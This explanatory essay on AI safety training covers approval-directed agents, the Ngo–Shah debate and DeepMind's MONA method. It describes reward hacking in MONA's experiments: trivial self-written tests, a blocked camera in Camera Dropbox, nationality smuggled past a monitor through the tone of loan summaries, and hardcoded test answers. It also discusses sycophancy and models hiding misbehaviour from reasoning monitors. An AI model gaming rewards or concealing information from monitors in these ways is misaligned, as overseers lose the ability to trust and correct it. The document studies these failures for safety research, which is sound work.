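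Zhang therefore classifies process reward models and AI judges as proxies unless somebody has checked them against restarts or similar tests. Of 42 papers the survey examined in full, 32 proposed ways to deal with the lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps. The survey doesn't rank the methods because the papers' experiments differ too much to compare.

When an assistant works with a person, the person's reply after each turn provides another signal. A person who says "No, the other file" rejects the last action and names a better one, giving both evaluative and corrective feedback. This feedback is immediate, takes the person no extra effort, and comes from someone who knows what the task is for.

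But replies are harder to interpret than button presses. A user who writes "now do the second chapter" has probably accepted the first, but may have given up on it. "Thanks" may refer to the last turn or to the whole conversation. Satisfied users may also say nothing, as Cobot's did, so a program that counts only explicit praise will miss much of their approval.

If a program credits each of the user's replies only to the turn before it, it relies on the user to foresee that turn's later effects, as value shaping always does. If it instead adds up the replies over a conversation, the assistant may get more thanks by spreading the work over ten turns than by finishing in two.

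## Whether step-by-step approval is safer than rewarding outcomes

An assistant that stretches out its work to collect more thanks mostly wastes time. A more capable agent that adds up future rewards could do serious damage, for example by disabling a check on its work so that every later result scores well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA* and define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

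A myopic learner gets no credit for the early steps of a plan whose reward comes later unless somebody approves of them. Value shaping might therefore make an agent safer as well as faster to train, provided the person giving approval is hard to fool.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described what he called an approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever action best serves its goal. TAMER already worked much like an approval-directed agent, except that it predicted a trainer's quick key presses rather than a considered opinion.

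Suppose an agent can cover a security camera today and collect undeserved rewards tomorrow. An agent that adds up rewards over time will credit tomorrow's rewards to covering the camera. An approval-directed agent gets only the overseer's rating of the action, so training gives it no incentive to cover the camera if the overseer would reject that.

Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm under this approach. An overseer who rates actions carelessly will get a careless agent, whereas a slightly wrong goal could give a capable agent a reason to work against its designers and hide the error from them. However, an approval-directed chess program plays moves that look good to its overseer, which may not be the best ones. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and simple overseers and improving both together.

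The size of the ratings can matter as well as their order. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 0.995 to an unnecessary detour, the detour's expected rating rises to just over 0.995 and the agent takes it.

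### Ngo and Shah on what approval adds

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued online that myopic training has no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, who was later senior author on *MONA*, defended myopic training.

Ngo pointed out that any set of approvals M(s, a) is the optimal Q-function for some reward function, namely

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Suppose an overseer of the row of six cells rates each move at its optimal value. The formula gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 for going right from cell 3, 1 − 0 = 1 for the last move, and 0 for every move to the left. These are the original task rewards, so a learner that maximises immediate approval should arrive at the same policy as one that maximises the sum of these rewards, including any dangerous plans the policy contains.

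Shah accepted the equivalence but saw no reason to convert approval feedback into rewards. He argued that the feedback has already solved the credit assignment problem, and that converting it makes the agent solve the problem again.

His main argument was that a small mistake in a reward function can end up rewarding catastrophic behaviour, because gaining power helps with almost any goal. A small mistake in approval is less likely to do so, since the overseer would have to approve the catastrophic actions themselves. In the boat race, for example, a person rating each action wouldn't have approved of the agent circling repeatedly to hit targets.

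Ngo replied that an overseer who wants a competent agent has to approve actions for their expected results, so actions that gain power will earn approval too. If the overseer would notice and reject such actions, a designer could just as well penalise them in the reward. Forecasting results is also harder than observing them. When an agent sends an email, an overseer giving approval has to judge it as it goes out, instead of waiting for the answer as they could when giving rewards.

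Shah suggested that the overseer could watch the whole run before rating each action. Ngo objected that this removes the protection against manipulation, because if a series of actions misleads the overseer about the final result, the overseer will approve every action in the series, just as a far-sighted learner would have credited them all. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation shouldn't let the run go on long enough for it to happen.

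They agreed that training an agent myopically doesn't make it think myopically, since predicting a far-sighted overseer's ratings may require planning. They still disagreed mainly about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought people could, as long as the overseer was more intelligent than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

### How MONA works

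MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method from Google DeepMind that puts these ideas into practice. Each step of training has four parts:

1. The agent takes an action a in state s.
2. The environment gives an immediate reward, rᴵ, which is often zero.
3. The overseer forecasts how much the action will help with the rest of the task and gives this forecast as a second reward, rᴬ. The overseer must not base it on what the action actually led to.
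4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase rᴵ + rᴬ for that action, and passes nothing back from later steps.

This is value shaping with a small immediate reward added. In the formula for Q, the overseer's forecast replaces the next state's discounted value. For going right from cell 3, rᴵ is 0 and an accurate rᴬ is 0.81, so their sum is the optimal Q. The learner's discount factor is 0 because the forecast already accounts for future rewards.

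Farquhar and colleagues note that the heuristic method of Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan has a form similar to MONA's but lengthens the agent's horizon during training. MONA keeps the horizon short because the agent's overseer may not understand the strategies it discovers from long experience.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the overseer scores the tests before seeing the program.

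| Tests the model writes | Overseer's score for the tests | Program's later score on those tests | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

A learner that adds up its rewards across steps will write trivial tests. A learner trained with MONA writes thorough ones, because it compares only the overseer's approval of each option, which is 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for trivial ones. The overseer needs just a slight preference for thorough tests, and doesn't have to realise that trivial tests are a way of cheating.

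If the overseer gave both sets 0.9, MONA would not push the model toward either one, and which set it wrote would depend on its existing habits. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, acknowledged in a podcast interview with Filan (2025) that this affects how to interpret their experiment. The AI grader was told to check only whether tests were correct, but it probably also gave higher scores to more thorough ones.

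Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

### Three experiments

The researchers tested MONA in three environments designed to allow multi-step reward hacking. The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards at each step, so the two methods differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

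In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for simple programming problems and then wrote programs to pass them. It was already good at such problems, so it was instructed to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Over ten runs of each method, the models given ordinary training wrote correct but very simple tests that a faulty program could pass. They earned more reward than the MONA models but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

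In the second, the same model judged invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Another model penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

Models given ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Their performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, so the summaries must have conveyed that information. For example, when a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary described these finances favourably if the teacher was Welsh and as a cause for concern if the teacher was English. MONA models scored about as well as is possible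 without using nationality, and changing it made no difference to their performance.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run once it sees a box go in. An agent can block the camera with one box, then put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents that looked many steps ahead learned to do this, while the fully myopic agent with an accurate forecast pushed in a single box as intended. With noisy forecasts, agents with a very short horizon sometimes failed at the task, but the researchers could still find a somewhat longer horizon that gave good performance without cheating.

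Because the baseline was matched, this is good evidence that shortening the horizon prevented the cheating. It is much weaker evidence about real AI agents, since both language model tasks lasted only two steps. Lindner said the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, asked what happens when the forecast comes from a learned model instead of an exact calculation. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to cheating, and the difference between these probabilities served as approval.

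| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with the intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data that the original team released, so they confirm the published figures but don't replicate the training. The last column comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, while the original work used about a million. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so its 0% is weak evidence of whether learned approval is safe.

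### An agent limited by its overseer's foresight

If approval is the only source of foresight in training, the agent won't learn a plan whose early steps make no sense to the overseer, even if the plan is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

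Using MONA means giving up strategies that nobody understands. In Go this would only hurt performance, because the rules define winning exactly. In tasks with imperfect rewards, such a strategy may be brilliant, or it may score well only because the reward is wrong. MONA therefore makes most sense where people trust neither their measure of the outcome nor their ability to spot cheating.

Lindner answered the capability objection by arguing that evaluating an idea is easier than having it. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he wouldn't have thought of it, so an agent trained on his approval might become a better researcher than he is. The Deep TAMER agents that outscored their trainers at Bowling are an example of this effect, though in a much simpler task than research.

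Filan suggested a more direct test: training a Go program on a strong amateur's move evaluations and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur's level. The result would measure how much capability is lost by training on step-by-step approval instead of outcomes, which for now is estimated mostly by intuition.

Good forecasts also take a lot of work. The overseer can consult experts or commission a research project before rating a step, but an outcome reward may need only an automatic check. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of that time, except where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable. Otherwise, they advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

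### When approval depends on results

An overseer could forecast better by seeing what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of a model make the decision from each summary, then used the result as approval for that summary. The training was still myopic, but the cheating came back. The model being trained learned to convey the nationality through the summary's tone, which swayed the frozen model's decision.

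Farquhar and colleagues therefore arrange ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. They rank the methods roughly as follows, from safest to least safe:

- The overseer considers whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
- The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
- The overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on the result.
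- The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result.
- The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores that.
- The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer passes the reward back to each step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

This ranking complicates the case for the step scores that have worked best in mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues cite *Math-Shepherd*, which scores steps by sampling continuations, among the methods that MONA's rule excludes. Such scores may assign credit very well, but they bring back the outcome-based pressure that MONA is meant to remove.

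Approval based on a forecast can still reward outcomes, even if nobody runs the task to the end. Traders betting on the loan decisions might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

Filan pointed out that this creates a danger when the overseer correctly foresees a good result but not how the agent will get it. For example, an agent might hand a task to a company that reliably meets its targets by methods the overseer can't inspect. An overseer with less foresight, who can't see that a trick will work, has no reason to reward it, and one who fully understands the trick will reject it. Lindner agreed that the dangerous case could happen but thought the other two more likely.

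Ngo had made a similar argument using the example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book. If the book would contain persuasive propaganda in favour of AI, the overseer may be won over by imagining it and approve the opening. Lindner accepted that such a manipulative policy could score well under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, because each small change leading to it would have to look good to the overseer at the time.

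Filan then described a case where each change would look good. An agent that designs chemicals happens to find one that makes people slightly drowsy and content. The overseer expects to rate it favourably later and so approves it now, which pushes the agent toward stronger versions. Lindner had no argument against this story except that it seemed unlikely.

### Deceiving the rater in a single step

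MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, models sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The researchers prevented this by penalising long programs.

Developers usually train chatbots on human ratings of single replies, which Lindner described as already a kind of MONA. Chatbots can still learn sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, because a flattering answer earns approval immediately.

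Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect than multi-step cheating, since the agent has fewer options and can't first lead the overseer into an unfamiliar situation. This depends on how much happens in one step. An hour of an agent's work could count as a single step, and that may be enough time to do serious harm. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo.

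Arbital's *In defense of maximization* proposes giving the overseer help from other AI systems. These systems could look for the strongest objections to a proposed action, or two agents with rival proposals could argue while the overseer moderates. This would make the overseer harder to fool only if the other systems don't share the agent's blind spots or its reasons to mislead.

### Why some developers don't grade written reasoning

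Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it, often with the help of other models, to check for signs of misbehaviour. The process reward models used in mathematics score this kind of text. When the aim is safety, however, rewarding reasoning that looks honest may make it unreliable as evidence, because the model could learn to write such reasoning regardless of what actually determines its actions.

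Some developers therefore train a model on its actions and give no feedback on its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes keeping this reasoning hidden from the automated graders that help set rewards. The general evidence for this practice is that models penalised for revealing misbehaviour in their reasoning can learn to hide it and keep misbehaving.

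Developers can accidentally let graders see a model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought (CoT), during training. This happened during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI was less concerned about these particular incidents after analyzing them, and the reviewer mostly agreed. OpenAI has also released tests that other developers can use to track whether monitoring written reasoning remains reliable.

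Training can still affect reasoning that graders don't see. Group-relative training, for example, credits the reasoning along with the rest of a successful answer, so a habit of concealment that helps a model succeed can still spread. The loan experiment suggests such a habit can spread without a penalty. In one version, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still left nationality out of its summaries and hid it in their tone, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.
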